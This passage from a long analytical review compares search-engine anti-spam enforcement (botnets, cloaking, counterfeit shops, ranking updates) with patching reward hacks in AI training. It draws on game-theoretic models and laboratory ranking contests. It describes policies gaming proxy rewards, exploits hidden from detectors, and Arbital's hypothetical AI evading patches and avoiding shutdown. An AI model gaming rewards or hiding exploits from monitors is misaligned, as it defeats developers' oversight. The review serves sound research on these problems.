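| Google's malware warnings on the botnet's results | About 2 days | 61% of the botnet's results on 15 April 2011, just before its busiest period |
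| Google's "hacked" labels on counterfeit results | 13–32 days | 2.5% of poisoned results |
| Court seizures of counterfeit shops' domains | 48–68 days | 3.9% of shops |

Even two days was slow for this botnet, which targeted searches that had suddenly become popular. Between 18 and 28 April 2011, it supplied 58% of the cloaked results the researchers found for trending searches. When they repeated a search a day after first seeing the botnet's pages there, the number of poisoned results had nearly tripled on average. Google's warnings and the cleaning of hacked sites then had an effect, and over the next two months the botnet's share of active poisoned results fell to 17%.

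The hacked sites faced little pressure from defenders. More than half of those that were eventually cleaned had been in the network for over two months. The researchers warned nearly 70 owners, and seven removed the software. The operator also carelessly kept sending links to almost all of the cleaned sites, where they were useless. Defenders apparently put too little pressure on the operator for this waste to matter.

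A crackdown on the fake antivirus programs that the botnet advertised seems to have stopped it. From July 2011, around the time of an FBI operation against that trade, almost none of the botnet's results sent people to scams. The evidence comes from one botnet and is mainly the timing, but the fall was much larger than anything the warnings had achieved.

The evidence that demoting spam pages reduces spammers' sales is mixed. In December 2013 the largest counterfeit campaign lost most of its places in the top 100 search results. Orders at its shops fell soon afterwards, and the shops stopped processing purchases. Wang, Der and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages, the "hacked" labels had put customers off, or the operators had given up. Another campaign had almost nothing in the top 10 for most of March 2014 but hundreds of results further down, and its orders held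 steady. Removing spam from the first page of results may therefore hurt spammers less than one would expect.

Google's ranking updates had a clearer effect on product reviews. Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page, a measure of how heavily the most commercial pages use them. It fell sharply after the updates of August and September 2022 and by less after those of February and April 2023. Several spam sites also disappeared from the results after the 2022 updates. The biggest fall came in the nine weeks between the first and second collections, so the data do not show how much each of the 2022 updates contributed.

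Bing's figure started higher and fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Bing may have cracked down on spam without announcing it. The researchers also suggest that Google's updates may have caused some pages to disappear. A site that has lost its Google traffic may not be worth running for its Bing traffic alone.

### How long the effect lasted

Domain seizures usually interrupted counterfeit shops only briefly. When one brand seized the domain of a counterfeit Abercrombie shop in February 2014, the campaign behind it redirected its doorways to a new domain within 24 hours. Campaigns replaced 187 of the 290 shops seized during the study, taking an average of 7 days for shops seized by one law firm and 15 days for those seized by the other. A shop ran for roughly two months before its seizure, so it lost between a tenth and a quarter of its selling time. Brands later seized 81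 of the replacements. One fake Chanel shop moved to its second domain before the brand seized the first.

The researchers saw no replacement for the other 103 shops. Some of these seizures may have worked permanently, which would be a better result than the study's general pessimism suggests. However, campaigns usually ran several shops and could send the same visitors to another one.

The effects of Google's updates lasted longer than those of the seizures but also faded, as affiliate-heavy pages gradually returned between updates. However, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, so the updates did more than delay it. The pattern looks like sharp drops followed by partial recoveries, which is decent evidence for the fifth prediction, at least over one year and for one kind of query.

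Bevendorff and colleagues also found that the variety of words on each page declined on all the search engines, which they take as a sign that quality may not have improved. This is weaker evidence because they measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and that ratio falls as a text gets longer, even if the writing is just as good.

### Where the spammers went

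The botnet's operator tried several replacements for fake antivirus programs, including cheap software, pages that infect visitors' computers, and an advertising network that paid for each click. None brought activity back to its old level. This is displacement, but to schemes that were worse for the spammer, and total spam from this source fell. The second prediction is only that cheating moves. It doesn't cover whether the next exploit is as good as the last, which matters at least as much to a developer deciding whether to patch.

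The botnet's software also contained a dated change log, so its technical changes are unusually easy to follow. In September 2010 the botnet began to recognise Google's crawler by its network address instead of the name it gave. In August 2011 it started altering copied images, for example by inverting them, to avoid Google's duplicate detection. That October it adjusted to a change in what Google told websites about where their visitors had come from. By March 2012 it redirected only visitors from Google's image search. Google's actions did not necessarily cause all of these changes, but at least the October one was a direct response.

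Other spammers stopped targeting popular searches. *The Ever-changing Labyrinth* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes "spider pools", which use large numbers of cheap domains to rank for rare search terms. The paper presents them as an alternative to older campaigns that search engines had learned to disrupt.

In the product reviews, the most common newcomers among the top sites were magazines, many of which had added a section of low-quality reviews to their ordinary journalism. This resembles the practice of borrowing another site's reputation, which Google banned in 2024. Some of the spam sites had started out as apparently genuine review sites, and others had probably changed hands. But Bevendorff and colleagues tracked only websites, so when a magazine replaces a spam site, the same marketers may have moved or different ones may have taken over. The counterfeit study could separate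 these cases much better because it linked shops to campaigns. An AI developer can separate them more easily still, since the policy that finds the second exploit is the same one that lost the first.

### Brands that rank themselves first

The 2026 measurements of AI answers come from the search trade. Lily Ray, founder of the search consultancy Algorythmic and a vice-president at the agency Amsive, studied lists in which a software company ranks the best products in its field and puts its own first. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026), she collected Google's AI summaries for 100 queries, such as "best help desk software", on three dates between April and June. Eighty of the queries produced a summary. The summaries cited 323 of these lists but did not recommend the list's own brand in 224 cases (69%).

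They tended to recommend famous rivals instead, often ones the list also named. For instance, the help desk company Pylon ranked itself first in its own list. Google cited the list but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which were all on it.

Ray reported a new measurement of 100 business software queries in October. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that brands that ranked themselves first were missing from the recommendations in 83% of the AI answers that cited their pages. Citations of such lists had also fallen by 38%. The omission rate may well have risen since June, but the June and October rates are not directly comparable, because the June rate is a share of lists and the October rate is a share of answers.

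Ray has a commercial interest in these results. She works with companies that Google has penalised, and consultancies like hers sell audits and help with recovery, so they benefit from a finding that the tactic is risky. But she published her queries, which makes the June count easier to check.

A bigger problem is that there is no baseline. Most of the omitted brands were much less well known than the recommended ones, so Google might have left them out whether or not they had published a list. Data from Scrunch, which sells tools for tracking AI answers, suggest instead that such lists help. Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, reports that AI answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited its own list, against 19% otherwise. A brand can therefore be missing from most of the answers that cite its list and still be mentioned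 more often than it would have been without one. Neither comparison shows what effect the list had, since an answer is probably more likely to cite a brand's page when the brand suits the question anyway.

Sources also disagree about ordinary rankings. Ray examined over 40 sites that began to lose Google traffic around 20 January 2026, many of which had published hundreds of self-ranking lists. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) cites earlier research in which several software brands lost 29–49% of their visibility within weeks. Indig, who advises companies on growth, then compared 2,400 queries in January and August. Lists of all kinds held the top position for about 19–20% of the queries in January and 15% in August. But PPC Land reports that 62% of the lists written by vendors gained traffic over the same period, with a median gain of 38%.

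Google may have punished the worst offenders and left the tactic alone, which would explain both results. The sample may also have survivorship bias. If Indig drew the vendors' lists from his August search results, the count would omit any list that Google had already removed from those results.

### Why Google's own figures look so much better

Google reported that in 2019 it discovered more than 25 billion spam pages a day, and that more than 99% of visits from its results led to spam-free pages. In the counterfeit study, 31–42% of the top 100 results for the five worst-affected brands were poisoned at some point. These figures come from different years, but they could both be right even for the same day, because the first percentage covers visits from all of Google's results and the second covers search results for only five brands.

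Google's percentage covers visits from every kind of search, and most people are looking for things like the weather or their bank. The researchers chose searches that spammers target. If such searches produced one visit in a thousand, and 40% of those visits ended at spam, they would add only 0.04 percentage points to Google's overall rate.

Measured rates of spam also depend on whether the unit is a search, a result or a click. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) found at least one malicious link among the top results in 36% of the Google and Bing searches it sampled. If each affected search had one malicious link in ten results, fewer than 4% of all the results would be malicious, and the share of clicks that went to them could be lower still.

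Google's count of 25 billion spam pages is less informative than the 99% figure. The count will rise if Google gets better at catching spam, but also if spammers make more of it, and it doesn't include the spam Google missed. An AI developer's count of the reward hacks that a monitor caught is hard to interpret for the same reasons.

### Honest sites caught by enforcement

None of these studies counted honest sites that wrongly lost rank, so they support the fourth prediction, that patches also hurt honest work, only indirectly. The updates of August and September 2022 pushed all the major review sites, including reputable ones, down in the results, though some may have deserved to drop.

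Google's "hacked" labels are a more definite example. Google labelled only a site's home page, while often only the inner pages redirected people to counterfeit shops. In those cases, the label discouraged visits to a hacking victim's harmless home page and left the dangerous pages unmarked. Labelling every poisoned result on the same sites would have covered about 50% more poisoned results. Google's choice to label only the home page was probably a policy decision rather than a technical limit, so this harm was avoidable.

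Ray reports that many of the sites demoted in January 2026 lost visibility across the whole domain, not just in the folders that held the self-ranking lists. The companies were at fault for the lists, but some of their useful pages presumably lost readers as well.

A proper estimate would require someone to judge which demoted sites were honest, and people disagree about that. When two members of Bevendorff's team sorted the most common sites into seven categories, they agreed on 76% of the sites. Most of their reported disagreements were over whether a site was a magazine, a content farm or outright spam, and wrongful demotion is most likely in such cases. They settled these disagreements in the site's favour. A search engine that did the same would hurt fewer honest publishers but let through more spam.

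### The spam that nobody recognises

Like the historical record, these counts include only the spam that somebody recognised. They miss some spam simply because the researchers' searches did not reach it. The fake Chanel shop's publicly accessible visitor statistics listed 174 doorways, and the searches had found 83 of them.

The counterfeit shops were harder to detect because they often used a form of cloaking that could work even when the server sent everyone the same page. A script covered the whole browser window with a frame containing the shop, so human visitors never saw the page underneath. The researchers' older crawler compared browser and crawler copies without running scripts, so it would have missed many of these pages. They had to build a second crawler that displayed each page in full and looked for a frame filling the window.

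With the old crawler alone, a campaign that switched to this trick would have seemed to stop. A fall in detected spam after enforcement can therefore mean either less spam or better-hidden spam. The test orders help distinguish the two because they don't depend on recognising spam pages. When the largest campaign's results disappeared in December 2013, its orders fell too, so it probably hadn't just moved its customers to pages that the crawler couldn't detect.

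Researchers can also get round this problem by planting spam themselves. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes researchers who invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' attempts with other topics mostly failed. Because they had written the false material, they knew what to look for and could count failures as well as successes, which is rarely possible in studies of real spammers. But their success rate depends on their own skill and effort, and a spammer with money at stake would probably have kept trying with the topics that failed.

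## What mathematical models of the contest predict

Field measurements show what happened on particular search engines in particular years. A mathematical model is used to derive what must follow from assumptions about who moves first, each side's goals and the resources each move takes. It can't show that real spammers or AI policies meet those assumptions, but it can show which predictions depend on an opponent and which require only a flawed score.

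### An adversary who edits spam

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models email spam as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary, and names web search as a similar arms race. Classifier learns from emails that nobody has tampered with, then labels new ones as spam or innocent. It gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones, most of all from blocking an innocent email. Adversary can edit spam but not innocent emails. It gains a fixed amount for every spam email that gets through and loses something with each edit.

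The classifier starts with naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each word as separate evidence and adds the evidence up. The adversary finds the cheapest edits that would get a spam email classified as "innocent", and makes them only if they cost less than the email would earn. In the simplest version, each added word costs 1 and a delivered spam email earns 20.

Classifier moves last, by working backwards from Adversary's best plan. For each email that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam emails that Adversary would have turned into this one. The researchers tried this on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list:

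| Filter | Adversary's edits | Spam missed | Innocent emails blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | None | 94 | 2 |
| Plain | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Plain | Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The aware filter blocked fewer innocent emails because Adversary seldom sends spam unedited, so an email that looks like untouched spam is probably innocent.

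These results rely on each player knowing the other's costs and methods. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough to beat it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear filters, which add up weighted features. Secrecy therefore gives a simple rule only limited protection. A policy in training can probably learn a reward model's rule more easily than a spammer can learn a filter's, because the policy receives a score for every output it tries.

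Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. In each round, Adversary trained its own copy of the latest filter and added the words that the copy rated most innocent. The aware filter beat the plain one in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's results alternated between two values. Words that Adversary added became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. Adversary then dropped them, the filter began treating them as innocent again, and Adversary went back to them. This is displacement back and forth between old exploits, and it happened because the filter learned only from the latest round.

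### Rules based on what is costly to fake

In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the rule-maker moves first and plans for the response. A player called Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Contestant, who knows the rule, can change their features from $x$ to $\Delta(x)$ at a cost $c$. With $h(x)$ as the correct verdict on the original features, the payoffs are

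$$\text{Jury: } \Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))], \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x,\Delta(x))]$$

Contestant gains 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, and will therefore make a change that costs less than 2 if it leads to acceptance.

The paper's example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books at home, a number that predicts success until parents learn the rule. Suppose the school wants families that own more than 50 books, and each book costs 0.04. If it asks for 51, a family with two books can buy the other 49 for 1.96, so almost everybody gets in. If it asks for 100, a family with 51 will pay 1.96 to qualify, but a family with 50 would have to pay 2 and stays out. The higher requirement sorts the families perfectly, even though they all know the rule. However, every family with between 51 and 99 books has to buy books it doesn't need, and Jury's payoff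 doesn't include that expense.

Hardt and colleagues proved that this approach works for all "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is an amount set by the new position minus an amount set by the old one. An efficient algorithm can then learn a threshold from labelled examples and come as close as desired to the best result any rule could achieve under gaming. That best result may still be poor. If books were free, no threshold would separate the families, just as a meta tag can't separate honest authors from spammers when filling it in takes both the same effort. For costs in general, even coming close to the best result is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

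The researchers also tested their algorithm on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer would lose a lot by deleting a web address, because the spam would no longer serve its purpose, and little by adding words. Their algorithm beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and with some error in the assumed losses. But the researchers calculated the spammers' responses from a formula for these losses, so the experiment could not include tricks that the formula left out.

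### When repeated retraining settles

Most developers don't solve a game before releasing a filter. They retrain it on whatever data arrive after the last release. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when this process comes to rest. Their model has one decision-maker and no explicit opponent. Releasing a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data with distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and the developer then picks the parameters with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on those data:

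$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

People who game a classifier are a special case, since their responses are one way for $\mathcal{D}$ to depend on $\theta$.

The main result requires the loss to be strongly convex, curving upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and smooth, with a slope that changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. It also requires that changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable point, where retraining again would return the same model. If any one of these conditions fails, in some cases retraining never settles.

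For example, suppose a search engine sets a ranking signal's weight each month to the signal's reliability in the previous month. Spammers target heavily weighted signals, so reliability is $1 - kw$, where $w$ is the weight and $k$ is the strength of their response. With $k = 0.5$, the weights run 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and settle at two thirds. With $k = 1$, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever. (Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is $k$, so $k = 1$ is exactly where the guarantee stops.)

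In the first case the engine has no reason to change the weight again, although spammers have reduced the signal's reliability by a third. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model need not be the best one, though the two are close when the data respond weakly to the model.

If the response is stronger, settling can be very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above the threshold, finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which there is probably no efficient method. The paper also proves that any method can need exponentially many rounds of retraining. Both results describe the worst case, and many real contests could be much easier. In the example with $k = 1$, the stable weight of 0.5 is easy to find.

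Keeping old data also helps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest alone. If the engine in the example averages the signal's reliability over all past months, the weights with $k = 1$ run 1, 0, 0.5 and then stay at 0.5. A filter that kept data from earlier rounds would probably have alternated less in Dalvi's repeated game too.

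A reward model that developers retrain on the policy's latest outputs has the same structure, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over directly. The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which a neural network's loss generally isn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this by treating the data as dependent on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. The theorem also requires the data to respond only weakly to changes in the model, but developers train a policy to respond strongly to the reward.

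### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The models so far ask how a rule performs once somebody has responded to it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is so good that raising it can never lower the true reward. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected totals that policy $\pi$ earns under the two rewards. The pair is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

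$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with every policy reachable by slightly changing its probabilities. Over such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two weighted sums increase in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

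One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1, and a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. Allowing random policies makes it hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with 60% probability, earns an average of 0.6 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking.

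Language models sample words from probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so the stricter result applies to them. It still applies if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets also contain open sets. For the same reason, it would still apply under a cap on KL divergence from the starting policy.

The theorem proves that a pair of policies exists on which the two rewards disagree, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the difference will be large. The paper itself states that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Its definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot would get little proxy reward for solving climate change, but nobody expects it to find a solution while learning to wash dishes. The paper also cites experiments in which both rewards rose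 together for a while before the true reward collapsed, and the theorem can't predict when that collapse will happen.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees who neglect whatever their employer can't measure. In their version, a policy divides limited effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The policy responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the true goal. Wang and Huang prove that it neglects the uncovered dimensions and that total value falls below the optimum.

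The loss can be small, though. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers half the dimensions, weights them correctly and drives half of the policy's behaviour. The policy then puts 80% of its effort into the covered half, but total value is only 5% below the best possible.

Wang and Huang also argue that hacking worsens without limit as developers give AI agents more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If every pair does, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred create at least 5,050. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. This fall in coverage is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily increase the harm. In the example above, the loss shrinks to about 3.5% when the evaluation covers a tenth of the dimensions and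 0.5% when it covers a hundredth, because most of the effort then goes to uncovered dimensions, in the right proportions to one another. The harm would grow if the reward put more and more weight on the few dimensions it did measure.

### Why patches may fail, and how they might generalise

A patched reward is still a proxy, so the hackability theorem applies to it too. The nearest unblocked strategy argument gives further grounds to expect the policy to find another exploit, because the options most similar to the blocked one often score well for the same reason it did.

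Arbital illustrates this with an imagined AI told to make people happy. It plans to give people heroin, so its programmers penalise heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, and it looks for one that isn't on the list. They ban forced drugging by the AI or its machines, and it plans to pay humans to do it. After more patches it behaves well, until it becomes capable enough to consider rewiring people's brains.

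The argument applies only if the AI is searching for whatever scores well, the options are too varied for anyone to list, and the developers cannot state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can safely forbid the centre square because it is easy to check that no other square serves the same purpose. Arbital's *Patch resistance* traces the repeated failure of patches to two causes. Some behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, helps with almost any goal, so the motive for it survives each patch. In other cases, what people want is complicated, and every simple definition of it gives its highest score to an outcome they would hate. Spam resembles the first case because spammers can still profit from traffic after a trick is blocked.

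One critic on Arbital's page replied that reasonable developers wouldn't build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of exceptions, since that design looks doomed anyway. The objection is fair for an AI's final goals but weaker for training, where developers do patch rewards one exploit at a time, as they did with the critique-writing model.

A patch can also create exploits. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament and exploited the rule that let damaged ships trade places with support ships. The organisers changed the rules, and by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new design had a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

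Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that an AI could escape the cycle by learning what successive patches have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase and the programmers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and so on for other colours. The robot could instead learn from these patches not to break vases of any colour. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, because the robot must recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

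Armstrong left open whether this would work for less obvious rules. He asked whether a system could infer from enough patches that it shouldn't imprison small children, and whether it could do so without learning to manipulate the people who write the patches. A preference for simple rules could help, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, but it could also hurt, because "get the human to press the reward button" is simple too.

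*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method for correcting a flawed reward. A developer trains a policy on the reward, asks people to compare the policy's behaviour with that of a safe reference policy, fits a correction to their answers, and repeats the process. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that people rejected, and tends to leave the reward alone where it already matched their preferences. For a version with extra exploration, the paper proves that, in a restricted setting, the average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

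The proof requires a finite environment and a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If an exploit is harmful because of something those features leave out, no number of comparisons can guarantee that the corrected reward will penalise it. Wang and Huang assume that the evaluation always misses some dimensions, so the two papers reach opposite conclusions largely because their assumptions differ on whether developers can list everything that matters.

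### One patch under a KL penalty

The one-in-a-million exploit described earlier, here called A, can also show what a patch does under a KL penalty. With a penalty of strength $b$, the best policy gives each behaviour $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is its starting probability and $r(y)$ its reward. At that point, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another gains nothing, because the change in penalty cancels the change in reward. If honest work starts with a probability close to 1 and an exploit scores one point more, the odds of the exploit against honest work are its starting probability times $e^{1/b}$:

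| Exploit's starting probability | Odds at $b = 0.05$ | Odds at $b = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: one in a million | 485 to 1 | 0.02 to 1 |
| B: one in a hundred million | 5 to 1 | 0.0002 to 1 |
| C: one in ten billion | 0.05 to 1 | 0.000002 to 1 |

At $b = 0.05$, exploit A makes up nearly 99% of the trained policy's behaviour and exploit B only 1%. If the developer blocks A, B's share rises to 82%, and total cheating falls only from 99.8% to 83%. Blocking B as well reduces cheating to about 5%, nearly all of it exploit C. A developer who stopped after the first patch would conclude that patching hardly works, although the second patch removes most of the cheating.

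An exploit overtakes honest work when $b\ln(1/\pi_0)$ is less than its reward advantage. At $b = 0.05$ the left side is 0.69 for A, 0.92 for B and 1.15 for C, so only A and B overtake honest work. Contestant follows the same kind of rule, gaming the test only when the cost of doing so is less than the value of acceptance. The KL penalty therefore deters a policy somewhat as expenses deter a spammer, and the developer sets the size of the penalty.

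The example also shows why a patch's breadth matters. A hundred variants of C, each with a starting probability of one in ten billion, would together be as common as B. Blocking them one at a time would do very little at first, but a patch that blocked what they had in common would remove them all.

Real training may not reach this optimum. Ten million outputs sampled from the starting policy would probably not include B, and the algorithm can't directly reward an output it never samples. But learning A could make B more likely if the two are similar, which the formula ignores because it treats every behaviour separately. The calculation gives the direction in which the reward pushes the policy but doesn't predict how fast the policy moves.

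### Which predictions follow

Displacement, the second prediction, has the strongest support from the models. In the KL example, it occurs whenever another exploit is still worth its penalty after a patch, even without an opponent. Total cheating can still fall with each patch, and it does in this example because a patch is assumed only to remove options. Eurisko's tournament shows that real rule changes can also add options.

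Skalse and colleagues show that almost any proxy could be hacked in principle. The first prediction, that every fixed rule eventually fails, also requires that somebody can reach the exploit and gain more from it than they put into it. The 100-book rule never fails under Hardt and colleagues' assumptions, but it would fail if books became cheaper, as domain names and link farms did.

Concealment is a special case of displacement in which exploit B is exploit A in a form that the detector misses. It occurs only if the developer includes the detector's verdict in the reward and there is a hidden version whose gain outweighs its penalty. None of these models includes a second detector outside the reward, so they can't predict how easily such a detector would spot the hidden version.

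The models differ on whether patches hurt honest work. In one model, families buy useless books, while Dalvi's aware filter blocks fewer innocent emails than the plain filter. In the KL example, blocking exploit A does not affect honest behaviour, but raising $b$ would. The fourth prediction therefore depends on how precisely a patch is targeted, which the modeller has to assume.

The fifth prediction is that the contest settles at a tolerated level of cheating. Whether it does depends mainly on how strongly the other side responds. Retraining settles when the response is weak, and may alternate or wander when it is strong. Under a fixed KL penalty, the optimal level of cheating depends on the penalty's strength and on which exploits remain. These results all assume a fixed set of possible exploits. If a policy gains new capabilities, as in Arbital's story, a settled contest could start again.

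## Laboratory contests with repeated rounds

Researchers can test such assumptions by running small contests with real players. The researchers rank a few texts, show the players the results, and let them revise their texts before the next ranking. Unlike outsiders who study a search engine, these researchers know the ranking rule and have every version of every text.

### Students competing for first place

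*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes the earliest of these contests, which involved 52 students on an information retrieval course. It used 31 search queries with commercial intent, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Five students competed on each query (six on one of them), and each student worked on three queries. For each query, the students all started from the same relevant example and wrote up to 150 words of plain text. From the second of the eight rounds on, they saw the previous round's rankings before revising their texts. High ranks earned extra exam credit.

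The ranking program combined 25 features of a text, such as how often it used the query words and how varied its vocabulary was. The students didn't know the features. The researchers never retrained the program, but they added rules around it. An exact copy of another text went to last place. If at least four of five annotators judged a text to be keyword-stuffed, it had a 50% chance of dropping one place. From the second round, the ranking also favoured texts that differed from the original example, because the researchers wanted more than minor edits.

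Losing students gradually imitated the winners. Raifer and colleagues studied texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. On features such as vocabulary and use of query words, these texts moved towards the values of recent winners, whether they had started above or below those values. The researchers also trained a classifier on how the texts changed, without any information about the ranking rule. In rounds with a new winner, it identified that winner about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess.

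The competition had not settled by the eighth round. Most students never held first place for more than three rounds in a row, and the most successful student won 11 of a possible 24 contests. But the winning texts had similar features throughout, so first place was passing between students who wrote in much the same way.

The share of relevant texts fell over the eight rounds, which Raifer and colleagues see as a harmful effect of optimising for rank. The rule favouring texts that differed from the example was probably partly responsible. Students barely changed the example in the first two rounds, but they added noise and irrelevant material once the ranking rewarded difference. This gives some support to the fourth prediction, that patches hurt honest work, although no comparison group played without the rule.

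Keyword stuffing mostly declined until the fifth round and then rose. The researchers had changed the payoffs in that round because many students weren't bothering to revise. Before the change, first place earned two thirds of a point and everyone else earned a third, so a student who did nothing still got half the winner's credit. Afterwards, the top three earned a point, two thirds and a third, and the others got nothing. The penalty for stuffing stayed the same. Other things could have changed between the two halves, but the timing suggests that the amount of cheating depends heavily on the reward for a high rank.

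### Why authors copy the winner

Copying makes sense for an author who can see the ranking but not the rule. Suppose texts lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to how often they use the query words. The rule gives the highest score to one unknown point, and scores fall on both sides of it. If a text at 0.2 loses to a text at 0.5, the highest-scoring point must be above 0.2, since otherwise the text at 0.2 would have won. The winning author has no reason to move. The losing author gains nothing by moving further down, but any point on the way to 0.5 might be the best one.

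Raifer and colleagues proved that moving towards the winner is an equilibrium if editing takes very little effort and each author wants to minimise their maximum regret at not having known the ranking rule. The proof does not support copying the winner's whole text. The real ranking program was more complicated than a rule with a single peak, but the students could not have known that.

*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that the same imitation has since appeared in contests between people and language models, and between language models alone. The restriction to a single query matters, however, because *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) proves that when authors want one page to rank for several queries, there may be no equilibrium.

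Imitation also spreads exploits, because when one author wins with a trick, the other authors can see the trick and copy it. Reinforcement learning does something loosely similar within one policy, since it reinforces a trick as readily as good work.

### Why the most relevant page need not come first

Search engines traditionally order pages by their estimated probability of being relevant. Under standard assumptions, this order is best for a fixed set of pages, but Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017) that it is not always best when authors change their pages in response to the rankings.

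In their example, two authors choose between a topic that attracts two thirds of searches and one that attracts the other third. An author profits only from searches where their page comes first. If both write about the popular topic, they each get a third of all searches. Switching to the other topic would also bring in a third, so neither has a reason to switch, and the third of searchers who want the other topic find nothing useful.

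Now suppose an author can cover both topics on one page, which gives readers 90% of the value of a dedicated page. Ordering by relevance always puts the dedicated page first, so an author who switches to a mixed page wins only the less popular searches, worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and is better off not switching. But if the engine puts the mixed page first in a random third of searches on the popular topic, switching is worth 0.9 × (1/3 + 2/9) = 0.5. The other author then does slightly better by switching too, with 0.45 instead of 0.44. Both end up writing mixed pages, and the total value to readers rises from 0.67 to 0.9.

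This randomised ranking improves the worst case, but it rules out a stable outcome possible under relevance ordering, in which the authors take one topic each and readers get the full value of 1. Ben Basat and colleagues also assume that authors profit only when readers benefit, so their model contains no spam. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) shows that relevance ordering often prevents play from settling when authors also want to stay close to their original text.

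If the result carries over to AI training, the reward model that most accurately judges a policy's current outputs may not be the best one to train against. Developers usually test reward models on a fixed set of outputs, so these tests wouldn't show which model would work best in training.

### Language models as authors

In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with small language models and ran 30-round contests on each of 30 queries. They compared the results with those of a seven-round student competition that used the same ranking function and also had four authors per query.

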